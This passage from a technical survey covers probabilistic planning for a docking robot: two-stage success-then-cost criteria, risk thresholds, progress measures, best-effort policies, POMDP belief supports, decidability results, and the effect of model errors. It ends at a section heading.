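When a failure is too serious to be assigned a finite cost, Kolobov and colleagues rank policies by their probability of reaching the goal and break ties by average cost over the successful runs. Their example is an expedition to Mount Everest, whose members may regard the cost of losing their lives as infinite.

The calculation has two stages. The first finds $P^*(s)$, the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state $s$, and discards every action that does not attain it. In the hall $P^* = 20/21$, so the ramp goes. The second stage removes the dead ends and changes the remaining probabilities to what they would be if we knew that the run was going to succeed:

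$$\delta'(s,a)(t) = \frac{\delta(s,a)(t)\;P^*(t)}{P^*(s)}.$$

For the door, the probability of docking becomes 0.2 × 21/20 = 0.21, the probability of staying in the hall is still 0.79, and the probability of falling is zero. In this new model the robot docks almost surely, after 1/0.21 ≈ 4.76 moves on average, and the usual methods for minimising cost work.

The second stage also rules out pointless actions. If the robot could wait in the hall, waiting would pass the first stage because it doesn't change the chance of docking, but the second stage would rule it out because every wait adds a move. A second door that is half as likely to open and half as likely to drop the robot gives the same chance of docking, but is ruled out because it takes more moves, 9.5 on average.

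Under this ranking, even the smallest gain in probability outweighs any number of extra moves. Suppose a slow door opens once in a thousand attempts and drops the robot once in 25,000. It succeeds with probability 25/26, or about 0.962, after 962 moves on average. The robot would choose it over the ordinary door, spending about 957 extra moves to gain one percentage point. Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, mention a more flexible version by Wray and colleagues, in which the designer allows some slack in the first objective to improve the second. With a slack of 0.02, the robot would choose the ordinary door again.

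A large enough finite penalty $D$ also forces the agent to maximise its probability of success, and the threshold depends on the model. With the ordinary door and the ramp, any $D$ above 72 is enough, but adding the slow door raises the threshold to about 104,000. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose $D$ in advance, although they find a suitable value is usually easy to guess.

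They also state, with only a sketch of a proof, that the two criteria have the same optimal policies above the threshold. This claim is too strong, because a finite penalty counts the cost of all runs and the two-stage method counts only the cost of successful ones. Suppose route A starts with one move, which docks the robot half the time and otherwise leaves it on a gallery. Crossing the gallery takes ten more moves and succeeds one time in ten. Route B takes four moves and docks the robot with probability 0.55, the same as route A. Successful runs on route A take 1.9 moves on average, so route A is optimal under the two-stage method. But over all runs route A takes six moves on average, so route B is better under every penalty above 60. A large penalty does still lead to the highest probability of success, as the theorem states.

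Kolobov and colleagues compared the two approaches on 21 problems from planning competitions, six about stacking blocks that may explode and fifteen about driving. A penalty of 500 produced policies that were optimal under both criteria on every problem, at least ten times as fast as the two-stage method. Raising the penalty to 500 million changed the running time by a factor of at most 1.5. The change was this small because heuristics recognised most dead ends immediately. Without them, the program had to raise its penalty estimate for each dead end step by step, and the running time grew by orders of magnitude.

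The two-stage method was slowest, relative to the other, on problems where success with probability one was possible. Its search starts from the optimistic guess that every state has value one, and when that guess is correct, the method can confirm it only by examining every state the agent could reach. Kolobov and colleagues point out that the faster method assumes that a policy that succeeds with probability one exists, while the two-stage method proves it. Graph analysis could also determine whether such a policy exists, but it usually needs the whole graph, which heuristic search tries to avoid building.

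### Limiting the chance of failure

Designers who can't assign a cost to a fall may still be able to say how much risk they would accept. Lacerda and colleagues describe a method by Ding, Pinto and Surana (2013) that minimises cost while keeping the probability of success above a threshold.

Suppose the robot may fall with probability at most 0.08 and should otherwise be as quick as possible. Trying the door twice before taking the ramp gives a risk of 0.0803, just above the limit. Trying it three times lowers the risk to 0.073, with an average of 2.91 moves. The robot can be faster within the limit if it chooses at random at the start. If it takes the ramp at once with probability 0.618 and otherwise uses only the door, its risk is exactly 0.08 and it needs 2.44 moves on average.

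Maximising probability alone never requires randomisation in a finite MDP, but here randomising saves half a move. Some designers may dislike the result because the limit holds only on average over the draw, and a robot that has drawn the ramp runs a risk of 0.1.

Lacerda and colleagues see it as a drawback that the designer has to supply the threshold in advance. If the threshold is above the best achievable probability, no policy qualifies, so it makes sense to compute that probability first. Several thresholds may apply at once, for example one for docking and one for avoiding people.

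### When part of the task is worth doing

A robot that has to check three offices and finds one locked can no longer complete its task. Its probability of success is now zero whatever it does, so maximising that probability gives it no reason to check the other two. Lacerda and colleagues ran into this problem with service robots in real offices and added a measure of progress.

Their method covers tasks that a finite run can complete. It translates the task into an automaton and gives each automaton state $q$ a distance $d(q)$ from completion. The distance is 0 once the task is complete. For other states from which the automaton can still reach completion,

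$$d(q) = \min_{q'} \left[\, d(q') + \log_2 \frac{2^{m}}{n(q,q')} \,\right],$$

where $m$ is the number of basic facts the task mentions, such as "the robot is in office A", and $n(q,q')$ counts how many of the $2^m$ combinations of these facts move the automaton from $q$ to $q'$. A step that few combinations allow counts as harder. If the task is to visit two offices, the distance is 2 at first, 1 after either visit and 0 after both. The robot earns progress equal to each reduction in distance, provided the automaton can't go back to the earlier state. This condition prevents the robot from earning credit repeatedly by undoing and redoing the same step.

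The distance depends only on the automaton, not on the building. If it also depended on the building, one locked door would make it infinite, and the remaining offices would again not count.

The planner first maximises the probability of completing the whole task, then maximises the expected progress, and finally minimises the expected time until no further progress is possible. Suppose one plan is certain to visit exactly two of three offices, while another visits all three with probability 0.1 and otherwise none. Because completing the task comes first, the planner picks the second plan, although the first visits far more offices on average. Lacerda and colleagues note that designers can swap the first two objectives.

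They tested the method on a simulated floor with six rooms. The robot had to visit three of them without entering a forbidden spot, for instance one where it might block a fire exit. Each door was open with probability 0.9, so the best possible probability of success was 0.9³ = 0.729. The direct route had a 0.2 chance of taking the robot through the forbidden spot, so under the policy the robot took a detour. The expected time was 17.27 seconds overall, 18.27 for successful runs and 14.58 for failed runs, which were shorter because a robot that finds a door closed has less left to do.

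A policy that only maximised the probability of success also reached 0.729, but it stopped at the first closed door. On these figures it would visit 2.44 rooms on average, compared with 2.7 for a robot that carries on. The two cannot be told apart by their probability of success, which is the same for both.

Lacerda and colleagues also compared their method with *weighted skipping*, which lets the designer set a penalty for ignoring each part of a task. This is more flexible because a robot may enter a forbidden area if that is the only way to reach an important room. On the test task, weighted skipping produced the same policy as their method but needed much larger models, and the program ran out of memory when the floor had eight rooms.

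The method also ran on real robots, some of which worked in offices and a care home for up to four months. The largest site covered more than 2,000 square metres and had four doors that someone had to hold open for the robot. Its task there was to collect an object from one person and deliver it to another, or bring it back if the recipient didn't take it. Building the 10,976-state model and computing a policy took less than seven seconds in total. Lacerda and colleagues don't report how often these deliveries succeeded, so the trial supports the claim that such planning is fast enough for a working robot but doesn't show whether the calculated probabilities were accurate.

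In these robots, probabilities below one result partly from a modelling decision. Each basic skill, such as passing through a doorway, has its own rule for how often to retry, and the planner treats a reported failure as final. Lacerda and colleagues chose this so that a robot would look for another way to reach its goal instead of repeating the same action forever, as "always door" does.

### Best effort without probabilities

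All these criteria except the measure of progress need numbers. Best-effort policies require only a list of what can happen. In *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023) describe best effort as doing nothing that would needlessly prevent the agent from achieving its goal.

The definition of a best-effort policy comes from game theory. One policy *dominates* another if it succeeds against every environment behaviour against which the other succeeds. It *strictly dominates* the other if it also succeeds against some behaviour against which the other fails. A policy is *best-effort* if no policy strictly dominates it.

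*LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) gives the example of a robot that has to build an arch out of blocks while a person at the same table can also move them. No policy guarantees the arch, because the person can always take it apart, so a standard program would report that the task is impossible and stop. A best-effort policy keeps building, since the person may help or at least not interfere.

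Best-effort policies always exist. If some policy succeeds against every behaviour of the environment, the best-effort policies are exactly the policies that do so. To find a best-effort policy, a program uses one graph to work out where the agent can force success and where it can succeed if the environment cooperates. In the first region the agent follows a policy that forces success, and elsewhere it follows one that keeps a path to the goal open. In the worst case this is no harder than looking for a guaranteed policy. In the 2023 experiments, the fastest version of the program outperformed leading tools that searched only for guaranteed policies.

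This definition treats the environment as a possible opponent, which makes it too permissive for a robot in a random environment. In the original example, where the door is harmless, an opponent could keep the door shut but leave the ramp safe. Against that opponent, "always door" fails and the ramp succeeds, so neither policy dominates the other and both are best-effort. But if the door opens at random, "always door" succeeds with probability one.

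*Beyond strong-cyclic* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022) defines a probabilistic version of best effort. After each history, a policy is *winning* if it will now succeed with probability one, *losing* if it will succeed with probability zero, and *pending* otherwise. Winning is the best grade and losing the worst. A policy is stochastic best-effort if, after every history that can occur under it, its grade is the best any policy could have there. If some policy succeeds with probability one from the start, the stochastic best-effort policies are exactly those that do, so in the example with the harmless door only "always door" qualifies.

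The definition also applies at later points in a run. Suppose a robot trying the risky door sometimes meets a caretaker who offers to carry it to the dock and always keeps that promise. No policy can guarantee this meeting, but if it happens, a robot following a best-effort policy must accept the offer.

Every policy that maximises the probability of success is stochastic best-effort, but some stochastic best-effort policies do not maximise it. Aminof and colleagues describe a single choice between an action that succeeds with probability 0.7 and another that succeeds with probability 0.1. Both are pending, so both are stochastic best-effort, though only the first maximises the probability of success. The table shows what to do in the hall under each criterion as the door becomes more dangerous, with the chance that it opens fixed at 0.2 and the ramp unchanged.

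| Door's risk of a fall per attempt | Highest probability of docking | Policy that attains it | Stochastic best-effort policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | always door | always door |
| one in a billion | 0.999999995 | always door | all |
| 0.01 | 0.952 | always door | all |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | ramp at once | all |

Maximisation switches from the door to the ramp when the door's risk passes about 0.022. The best-effort criterion accepts the ramp, which fails one time in ten, as soon as the door's risk is above zero, even where the door fails only five times in a billion.

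Best effort is therefore more useful for ruling out policies than for choosing one. If the robot could also wait in the hall, waiting forever would fail the criterion because it gives up a chance of docking, but waiting for a year and then taking the ramp would meet it. Designers who have even rough estimates of the probabilities can use them to maximise the estimated probability of success. In a finite model with a temporal-logic goal, a finite-memory policy found this way is also best-effort under the true probabilities, provided the estimates are right about which outcomes are possible.

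A year later, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues based the stochastic version on dominance too, in *Stochastic Best-Effort Strategies for Borel Goals*. One policy dominates another if its probability of success is at least as high in every environment with the same possible outcomes, whatever their probabilities. They proved that undominated policies exist for every goal that can be built from cones by taking complements and countable unions, which includes every specification considered so far.

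The new definition is needed because the older one can be impossible for a policy to satisfy in all these environments. Suppose an agent must choose between two random walks and doesn't know which of them drifts towards the goal. In one environment the first walk reaches the goal almost surely and the second may not, and in the other the roles are reversed. Neither choice has the best grade in both environments, but neither dominates the other, so both count as best-effort under the new definition. For temporal-logic goals and policies with finite memory, the two definitions agree.

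### When even the value is zero

Docking ends when the robot reaches the dock, and nothing can go wrong after that. If the robot instead has to patrol the hall forever without falling, and each round carries the same risk $r > 0$ of a fall, it survives $n$ rounds with probability $(1-r)^n$. This tends to zero as $n$ grows, so the value of the patrol is zero.

The same thing happens in every finite MDP with an empty winning region, since a successful run has to end inside that region. In the earlier example, the value is positive because the robot is safe once it reaches the dock.

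Suppose the robot can choose between a route with a risk of one in a million per round and another with a risk of one in a thousand. The difference matters in practice, but the robot survives forever with probability zero on either route, so neither is almost surely safe. Best effort doesn't help choose between them either, because every policy is losing from the start.

| | Risk of $10^{-6}$ per round | Risk of $10^{-3}$ per round |
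|---|---|---|
| probability of surviving forever | 0 | 0 |
| average number of rounds until a fall | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| the same at one round per hour | 114 years | 42 days |
| probability of surviving 100,000 rounds | 0.905 | less than $10^{-43}$ |

The routes do differ in how long the robot lasts on average and in how likely it is to survive a patrol of fixed length, which is a time-bounded query. The average alone can overstate how long a robot is likely to last. With a constant risk, about 63% of robots fall before reaching the average lifetime, and half of those on the safer route fall within 693,000 rounds.

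The value becomes positive again if the risk shrinks fast enough. Suppose the robot gets more careful with practice, and the risk in round $n$ is $1/n^2$, counting from $n = 2$. The probability of surviving up to round $N$ is

$$\prod_{n=2}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\right) = \prod_{n=2}^{N} \frac{(n-1)(n+1)}{n \cdot n} = \frac{N+1}{2N},$$

because almost all the factors cancel. This tends to 1/2, so the robot patrols forever with probability one half. If it is still patrolling at the start of round 1,000, the probability that it never falls is 0.999. It never reaches a state in which survival is almost sure, and yet the value is positive, which is possible only because the model needs infinitely many states to keep track of the round.

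If the risk shrinks too slowly, the robot's probability of surviving forever is zero. For example, if the risk in round $n$ is $1/n$, starting from round 2, the robot survives through round $N$ with probability $1/N$, which tends to zero. In general, if the risk in every round is below one, the robot has a positive chance of surviving forever exactly when the sum of the risks is finite.

By the same arithmetic, a robot that keeps retrying may still never succeed. Aminof and colleagues compare an action that succeeds with probability 1/3 at every attempt with one whose chances are 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. In both cases, every attempt can succeed and a failed attempt does no harm. The first action succeeds almost surely if the agent keeps trying, but the second succeeds with a probability of only about 0.44, even if the agent never stops trying.

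## What changes when the agent cannot observe its full situation?

In a finite MDP, an agent that can reach its goal limit-surely can also reach it almost surely. This no longer holds when the agent cannot see which state it is in. Suppose the robot comes to two identical doors, one leading to the dock and the other to the stairs, with both arrangements equally likely. It can open a door, which ends the task, or listen for the hum of the charger. Each time it listens, the hum seems to come from the correct side with probability 0.85 and from the wrong side otherwise. This is a version of the "tiger" problem, a standard benchmark in which a tiger waits behind one of the doors.

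A sensible policy is to listen until one side leads by $n$ reports and then open the door on that side. Each report for the left multiplies the odds that the dock is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each report for the right divides them by the same number. Only the lead matters, so the policy succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + (0.15/0.85)^n}.$$

| Required lead | Probability of docking | Average number of reports |
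|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.9945 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 0.9999991 | 11.4 |

The value is therefore 1, but no policy attains it. If the robot never opens a door, it never docks. Under any other policy, it sometimes opens a door after a finite series of reports. Any such series could occur with the dock on either side, so the robot may open the wrong door and fall. It can succeed limit-surely but not almost surely. Eleven or twelve reports are usually enough to bring the risk below one in a million.

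The same gap can arise when the agent receives no information at all, as in an example discussed in *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025). A hidden switch flips with probability one half at each step, and the agent must not commit before the switch has flipped. If it waits $n$ steps before committing, it fails with probability $2^{-n}$, which is never zero. In the full example, the agent has to repeat this task forever.

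### Observations and beliefs

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a finite set of observations to an MDP. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to next state $s'$ and observation $o$ with probability $\delta(s,a)(s',o)$. The agent sees $o$ but not $s'$, so its policy can depend only on its past actions and observations. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the observation always identifies the state. In a *blind* POMDP, the opposite extreme, every observation is the same, so a policy is a list of actions, possibly drawn at random.

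The agent's belief $b$ gives the probability of each state in the light of everything the agent has done and observed. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_s b(s)\,\delta(s,a)(s',o)}{\sum_s \sum_t b(s)\,\delta(s,a)(t,o)}.$$

In the listening example, the robot starts by assigning probability 0.5 to each side. After one report for the left, the probability it assigns to the left is 0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85.

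A belief contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the future, so one can treat any POMDP as a fully observable MDP whose states are beliefs. This MDP is usually infinite. Even the listening example has a different belief for every possible lead.

The belief support is the set of states to which the belief gives positive probability, so it is much coarser than the belief itself. In the listening example, it stays {dock left, dock right} until the robot opens a door, however one-sided the reports are.

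### A finite model for almost-sure reachability

Whether an agent can reach a goal almost surely depends only on its belief support. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, build their method on this fact, which has a short proof. The probability that a policy $\sigma$ succeeds from a belief $b$ is an average over the states the agent may be in:

$$\Pr^{\sigma}_{b}(\text{reach the goal}) = \sum_s b(s)\,\Pr^{\sigma}_{s}(\text{reach the goal}).$$

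An average of probabilities equals 1 only if every term with positive weight is 1. So if $\sigma$ succeeds almost surely from belief $b$, it also succeeds almost surely from every state in the support of $b$, and from any other belief with the same support. This argument fails for success probabilities below 1, because the average then depends on the weights.

A POMDP with $N$ states has at most $2^N - 1$ belief supports, so one can build a finite MDP from them.

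1. Add an observation that tells the agent when it has reached the goal. This changes no probability of success, since nothing that happens afterwards matters.
2. Take the non-empty sets of POMDP states as the states of the new model.
3. For each set, action and possible observation, add a transition to the set of states the agent could then be in.
4. Give these transitions any positive probabilities and run the deletion algorithm, with the sets that contain only goal states as the goal.

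Junges and colleagues omit the first step when they state the reduction, but that step is necessary. Suppose the robot in the original hall keeps trying the door and cannot tell whether it has docked. Its belief support stays {hall, dock} and never becomes {dock}, so the algorithm would return "no" even though the robot docks almost surely.

In the two-door example, listening from the set {dock left, dock right} leads only back to the same set, and opening either door may lead to the stairs. So the algorithm deletes the set and correctly reports that the robot cannot succeed with probability one.

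The answer changes if one report in a hundred is an unmistakable signal that is always right.

| What the robot considers possible | Action | What it may consider possible next |
|---|---|---|
| dock left or right | listen | dock left or right; only dock left; only dock right |
| dock left or right | open either door | at the dock; at the foot of the stairs |
| only dock left | open left | at the dock |
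| only dock right | open right | at the dock |

The algorithm now deletes only the foot of the stairs and the actions that may lead there. The remaining policy is to listen until the unmistakable signal comes and then open the correct door. It succeeds almost surely but needs 100 reports on average, about nine times as many as waiting for a lead of 8.

Belief supports also show what the agent must remember. Junges and colleagues describe a maze in which three passages lead down from a corridor, one at each end and one in the middle. The middle passage leads to the goal and the other two lead to bad states. The robot sees only which directions it can move, so the three passages look alike. If it starts in an outer passage, it must first go up and later, in a passage that looks the same, go down. No memoryless policy can do both. In the worst case, a policy that succeeds almost surely needs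 a number of memory states exponential in the size of the POMDP.

### Tasks that never end

Belief supports still suffice when the agent must visit a goal infinitely often, but they do not suffice for parity objectives in general. Suppose somebody carries the robot back after every attempt and places the dock behind one of the two doors at random. The robot must now dock infinitely often but fall only finitely often.

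The robot can almost surely keep docking and fall only finitely often if it requires a lead of 1 in the first round, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and so on. The chance of a fall shrinks so quickly that the expected total number of falls is only about 0.19, so the total is almost surely finite. This policy needs infinite memory because it has to count the rounds. A robot that always waits for a lead of 3 keeps falling, about once every 183 rounds. Every other finite-memory policy either falls infinitely often with positive probability or stops docking.

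The belief-support MDP gives the wrong answer here because opening a door could always lead to a fall, and the model does not record how unlikely the fall has become. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the same structure, and another in which the belief-support MDP gives a wrong "yes". In the second example, the set of possible states never changes, although the probability of one of them tends to zero.

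If the robot can succeed limit-surely in a single round, it can succeed almost surely in the endlessly repeated task by accepting less and less risk from round to round. Belly and colleagues use this type of construction to prove that no algorithm can decide whether almost-sure success is possible for such objectives, because none can decide whether limit-sure success is possible for a single round.

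### What an algorithm can decide

The first two columns of results in the table come from Asadi and colleagues. The last column covers agents whose policies are limited to finite memory.

| Question | Reachability | Parity | Parity, finite memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent succeed almost surely? | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it succeed limit-surely? | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
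| What is the value, approximately? | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

"EXPTIME-complete" means that some algorithm solves the problem in exponential time, but none solves it in polynomial time on all inputs. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the correct answer on all inputs, however long it runs. Individual cases may still be easy, such as the two-doors example.

In *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) proved that if any finite-memory policy satisfies a parity objective with $d$ priorities almost surely, then one with at most $2^{3dN}$ memory states does. This bound leaves an algorithm only finitely many cases to consider. They argue that the restriction to finite memory loses nothing of practical value, because any controller engineers can build has finite memory.

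Restricting an agent to finite memory does not change the value, so it does not make the value easier to find. Suppose a policy reaches its goal with probability 0.9. Its probability of success within $k$ steps rises towards 0.9 as $k$ grows, so for some $k$ it is at least 0.899. An agent that follows the policy for $k$ steps and then acts arbitrarily needs only finite memory. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that finite-memory policies can come arbitrarily close to the value in every POMDP with a reachability objective.

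Value iteration over beliefs still approaches the value from below, so if the value is above 0.95, it eventually proves this. If the value is 0.95 or less, it may run forever, because no general method gives upper bounds that converge to the value.

### Why no algorithm can compute the value

The proof encodes Post's correspondence problem as a POMDP. The problem starts with a finite set of domino types, each with one string of zeros and ones on its top half and another on its bottom half. The question is whether some row of dominoes, using each type as often as needed, has the same string along the top as along the bottom. Emil Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm can answer this for every set of domino types.

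A blind agent lays dominoes one after another and then stops. A hidden coin toss at the start selects the top or the bottom row, and a second toss puts a hidden token in box A or box B. For each digit the agent adds to the selected row, the token stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it goes to A if the digit is 1 and to B if the digit is 0. If $x$ is the probability that the token is in A, a new digit $d$ changes it to $(x+d)/2$. In binary, this puts $d$ in front of the earlier digits of $x$, so each string gives a different final value of $x$.

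Suppose the hidden process "wins" if it selected the top row and the token ends in A, or if it selected the bottom row and the token ends in B. This has probability

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,x_{\text{top}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - x_{\text{bottom}}),$$

which is exactly one half if and only if the two rows match.

The agent maximises a probability, so the construction needs one more step to make "exactly one half" the best outcome. Two independent copies of the hidden process run on the same dominoes, and the agent reaches its goal if the first copy wins and the second does not. If each copy wins with probability $p$, the agent succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4 and equals 1/4 only when $p = 1/2$. If the agent has to lay at least one domino, it can reach its goal with probability 1/4 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that could compare the best probability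 with a threshold in every POMDP would therefore solve Post's problem. About twenty states are enough.

The difficulty extends beyond such borderline cases. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that, for any fixed $\varepsilon$ below one half, no algorithm can always tell whether a POMDP's value is at least $1-\varepsilon$ or at most $\varepsilon$, even when we know that one of the two holds. Therefore, no algorithm can approximate the value of every POMDP even to within one third.

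Some related problems are easier. Algorithms can approximate the value of every POMDP when there is a deadline or when later rewards are discounted. Fijalkow and colleagues also cite a 2025 result that algorithms can approximate the highest probability of staying safe forever in every POMDP.

### Experiments with the qualitative question

Programs can be useful despite an exponential worst case. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014), in *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications*, implemented the algorithm for finite-memory policies and tested it on standard robot models. The tasks included visiting area A, then B, then D while avoiding C, and visiting A and D infinitely often but B and C only finitely often.

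| Model | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| robot in an office hallway, small version | 120 to 453 | 0.7 to 5 seconds |
| robot in an office hallway, larger version | 184 to 709 | 1.2 to 20 seconds |
| two mazes with little feedback | 154 to 641 | 16 to 668 seconds |
| rover that samples rocks | 1,025 to 3,921 | 0.5 to 15 seconds |

The differences in running time have little to do with the number of states. The slowest case was a maze task with only 258 states, while the largest rover model took 15 seconds. The rover always knows its position and is uncertain only about which rocks are good. The robot in the maze starts at a random location and receives almost no feedback, so its belief supports are large. To exploit small supports, the program stores information only about the states the agent could currently be in, which makes its running time exponential in the size of the largest support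 the agent can reach, rather than in the number of states. Without this optimization, the program could not solve any of the examples.

In later work, Junges and colleagues try to avoid listing the belief supports at all. They search for winning regions with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. Their formula describes a memoryless policy, the states it can reach, and a ranking of those states that guarantees a path to the goal. A solution gives a policy and a set of states from which that policy wins. Their algorithm then adds a "shortcut", an imaginary action that leads straight to the goal from those states and to failure from all others, and calls the solver again.

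In the maze with three passages, the solver can first find a policy of wandering along the corridor and turning down at the middle passage. After that, "go up, then take the shortcut" is a simple policy for the outer passages. The combined policy has enough memory, though nobody had to specify the amount in advance.

Junges and colleagues tested this on twelve grid problems with up to about 13,000 states, limiting each run to 15 minutes. For example, an agent with a limited range of vision had to escape a faster pursuer.

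| Method | Problems solved from the starting position |
|---|---|
| SAT search with shortcuts | 12 |
| earlier SAT search, best settings found by hand | 11 |
| earlier SAT search, one fixed setting | 4 |
| model checking of the full belief-support MDP | 3 |

The shortcut method could also run until it found nothing more to add. This took at most 753 seconds, for a model with 816 states and about $10^{26}$ belief supports. Every region it reports is correct, but it may miss part of the full winning region. Junges and colleagues report that it missed nothing on their benchmarks, though the exact method finished on only three of them. The regions can also be used to block unsafe actions while an agent learns.

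These programs leave the value open. Since 2024, several researchers have looked for natural classes of POMDPs in which the undecidable questions become solvable.

### Agents that sometimes learn exactly where they are

Undecidability arises because the agent's uncertainty can accumulate without limit. Belly and colleagues therefore study POMDPs in which the agent learns its exact state from time to time. In a *strongly revealing* POMDP, every transition has some chance of producing an observation that identifies the new state. The two-door example with the unmistakable signal is strongly revealing, provided the robot also notices whether it has reached the dock or the stairs.

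For this class, the belief-support MDP gives the correct answer for every parity objective, so almost-sure analysis is EXPTIME-complete. Asadi and colleagues, who call the class "revealing", proved that limit-sure and almost-sure success coincide and that there is always a policy that attains the value. An algorithm can approximate that value in exponential time.

Their method first finds the states from which the agent, if it knew it was there, could satisfy the specification almost surely. The value is the best probability of reaching one of these states *and knowing it*. To calculate this, they consider an agent that picks at random among the actions that preserve its chance of success. With $N$ states, $A$ actions and smallest positive probability $c$, within $N + 2$ steps this agent knows that it has either reached a suitable state or lost every chance of doing so, with probability at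 least

$$q = c^2 \left(\frac{c}{A}\right)^{N}.$$

The lemma from the probability-one proofs then applies, with blocks of $N+2$ steps. It gives a finite deadline after which little probability remains undecided, and the rest is a calculation on a fine grid of beliefs. The deadline can be exponentially long, so this mainly proves that the calculation is possible.

We don't know how often real systems satisfy the condition. Belly and colleagues conjecture that such revelations are common, and mention systems that occasionally reset in a way the agent can observe. But a reset guarantees only the weaker property that the agent almost surely knows its exact state infinitely often. This is enough to decide whether the agent can almost surely visit a goal infinitely often, or almost surely avoid a bad state from some point on, but almost-sure parity remains undecidable. We can see why by adding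 to the endless task with two doors a small chance at each step that somebody calls the robot back to the start. The robot then always knows when it is at the start, but it still has to guess where the dock will be next.

The strong condition requires some chance that an observation will reveal everything hidden from the agent. A robot that occasionally reads a location marker may meet this condition if only its position is uncertain, but not if it also has a fault that no sensor can detect. Such revealing observations may be so rare that the guarantee is of little use. If one report in a million were unmistakable, the robot at the two doors would succeed almost surely, but it would need a million reports on average.

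Belly and colleagues also suggest using the class to analyse arbitrary POMDPs by adding a small chance of an announcement to every transition. The extra information can only help, so an agent that cannot succeed almost surely with it cannot do so without it. Another test, which requires less computation and should be tried first, assumes that the agent can observe everything. A robot that has to choose a door at once passes this full-observation test but fails the announcement test, because the announcement may come too late. Passing either test does not prove that the agent can succeed almost surely in the original POMDP. The original two-door problem passes both, although no policy succeeds in it almost surely.

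One experiment compared an implementation of the algorithm with three standard reinforcement learning methods on a revealing version of the tiger problem. None of the learned policies matched the exact policy computed by the algorithm. Training lasted only 10,000 steps with default settings, so the comparison is weak evidence of what longer training could achieve.

### Agents that never lose track

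Fijalkow and colleagues introduced a class of POMDPs in 2026 that restricts uncertainty differently. A POMDP is *posterior-deterministic* if the current state, the action and the observation together always determine the next state. The agent's belief support therefore never grows, and once the agent knows its state, it always will, though it may never become certain of it.

The two-door example belongs to this class even without the unmistakable signal, because the dock doesn't move while the robot listens. The class also includes all ordinary MDPs, and any problem in which a robot sees its position but doesn't know which of several maps of the building is correct, if it starts with a probability for each map.

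For these POMDPs, an algorithm can approximate the maximum probability of reaching a goal to any desired precision. It explores the tree of beliefs reachable from the starting belief and simplifies that tree.

- If the agent can keep collecting evidence without giving anything up, the algorithm calculates as if the agent already had the answer. At the two doors this gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the correct value, in one step.
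- If staying brings no new evidence, only finitely many beliefs can occur in the meantime, and the algorithm compares the ways of leaving.
- If a state has become very unlikely, the algorithm drops it and adds its probability to the error.

The third rule handles an agent that grows more confident but never receives the observation that would make it certain. Because belief supports never grow, the algorithm can drop states only a limited number of times on each branch, which keeps the total error below the chosen tolerance.

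The theorem's bound on running time is triply exponential, so it does not guarantee that the algorithm is fast. An approximation also cannot prove that the value is exactly 1 or that some policy attains it. The belief-support MDP can be used to check separately whether a policy attains 1, and in the two-door example none does.

The class is realistic for hidden facts that stay fixed, such as a map or a diagnosis, but not for a position that can change without being observed. In the hallway models, a move sometimes fails, and the sensors detect only nearby walls. If the robot sees the same walls whether or not it moved, the observation does not determine its new position, so the condition fails.

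### Bounds for other models

Outside these classes, PRISM and Storm can still compute lower and upper bounds on the best probability of reaching a goal. They replace the infinite set of beliefs with a finite one, by using a grid or by cutting off the exploration. The bounds are correct and often all a designer needs. For example, a lower bound of 0.93 is enough to show that a requirement of 0.9 can be met, whatever the upper bound is. But Fijalkow and colleagues note that the two bounds are not guaranteed to converge in general, so if a requirement lies between them, more computing time may not show whether it can be met.

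Another way to get an upper bound is to give the imaginary agent extra information, such as telling it at each step which state it has just left. Any concrete policy gives a lower bound. At the two doors, the policy of waiting for a lead of 3 proves that the value is at least 0.9945, so the value lies between 0.9945 and 1.

The most successful practical planners for POMDPs, such as point-based value iteration and heuristic search value iteration, handle larger problems, but their guarantees hold only for discounted rewards. The discount changes what the agent should do. If docking earns a reward of 1 and each step multiplies it by 0.95, the best policy at the two doors is to open one as soon as its side leads by 2, and the robot falls 3% of the time. With a factor of 0.99, the robot waits for a lead of 3 and falls about 0.5% of the time. Reducing the risk further requires a factor still closer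 to 1, and Junges and colleagues warn that this drastically reduces the size of the problems such planners can handle.

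## What becomes of each guarantee when the model is wrong or learned from data?

Engineers estimate probabilities, such as a 0.2 chance that a door opens, from trials or experience, and the estimates contain errors. Chatterjee and colleagues give this as a reason to ask the qualitative question about robot tasks, because its answer is robust to errors in the transition probabilities. The deletion algorithm uses only the support of each action, so an error that leaves every support unchanged cannot change its result.

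Suppose the door actually opens with probability 0.02. "Always door" still docks the robot with probability one, but it takes 50 attempts on average instead of five. The value is also still 1. In a finite MDP the value is 1 exactly when some policy succeeds almost surely, so it stays at 1 under any model error that leaves such a policy available. But the error can change the probability of meeting a deadline. The probability of docking within 21 steps is 0.35, not the 0.99 the designers expected.

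### Errors that leave the possible outcomes unchanged

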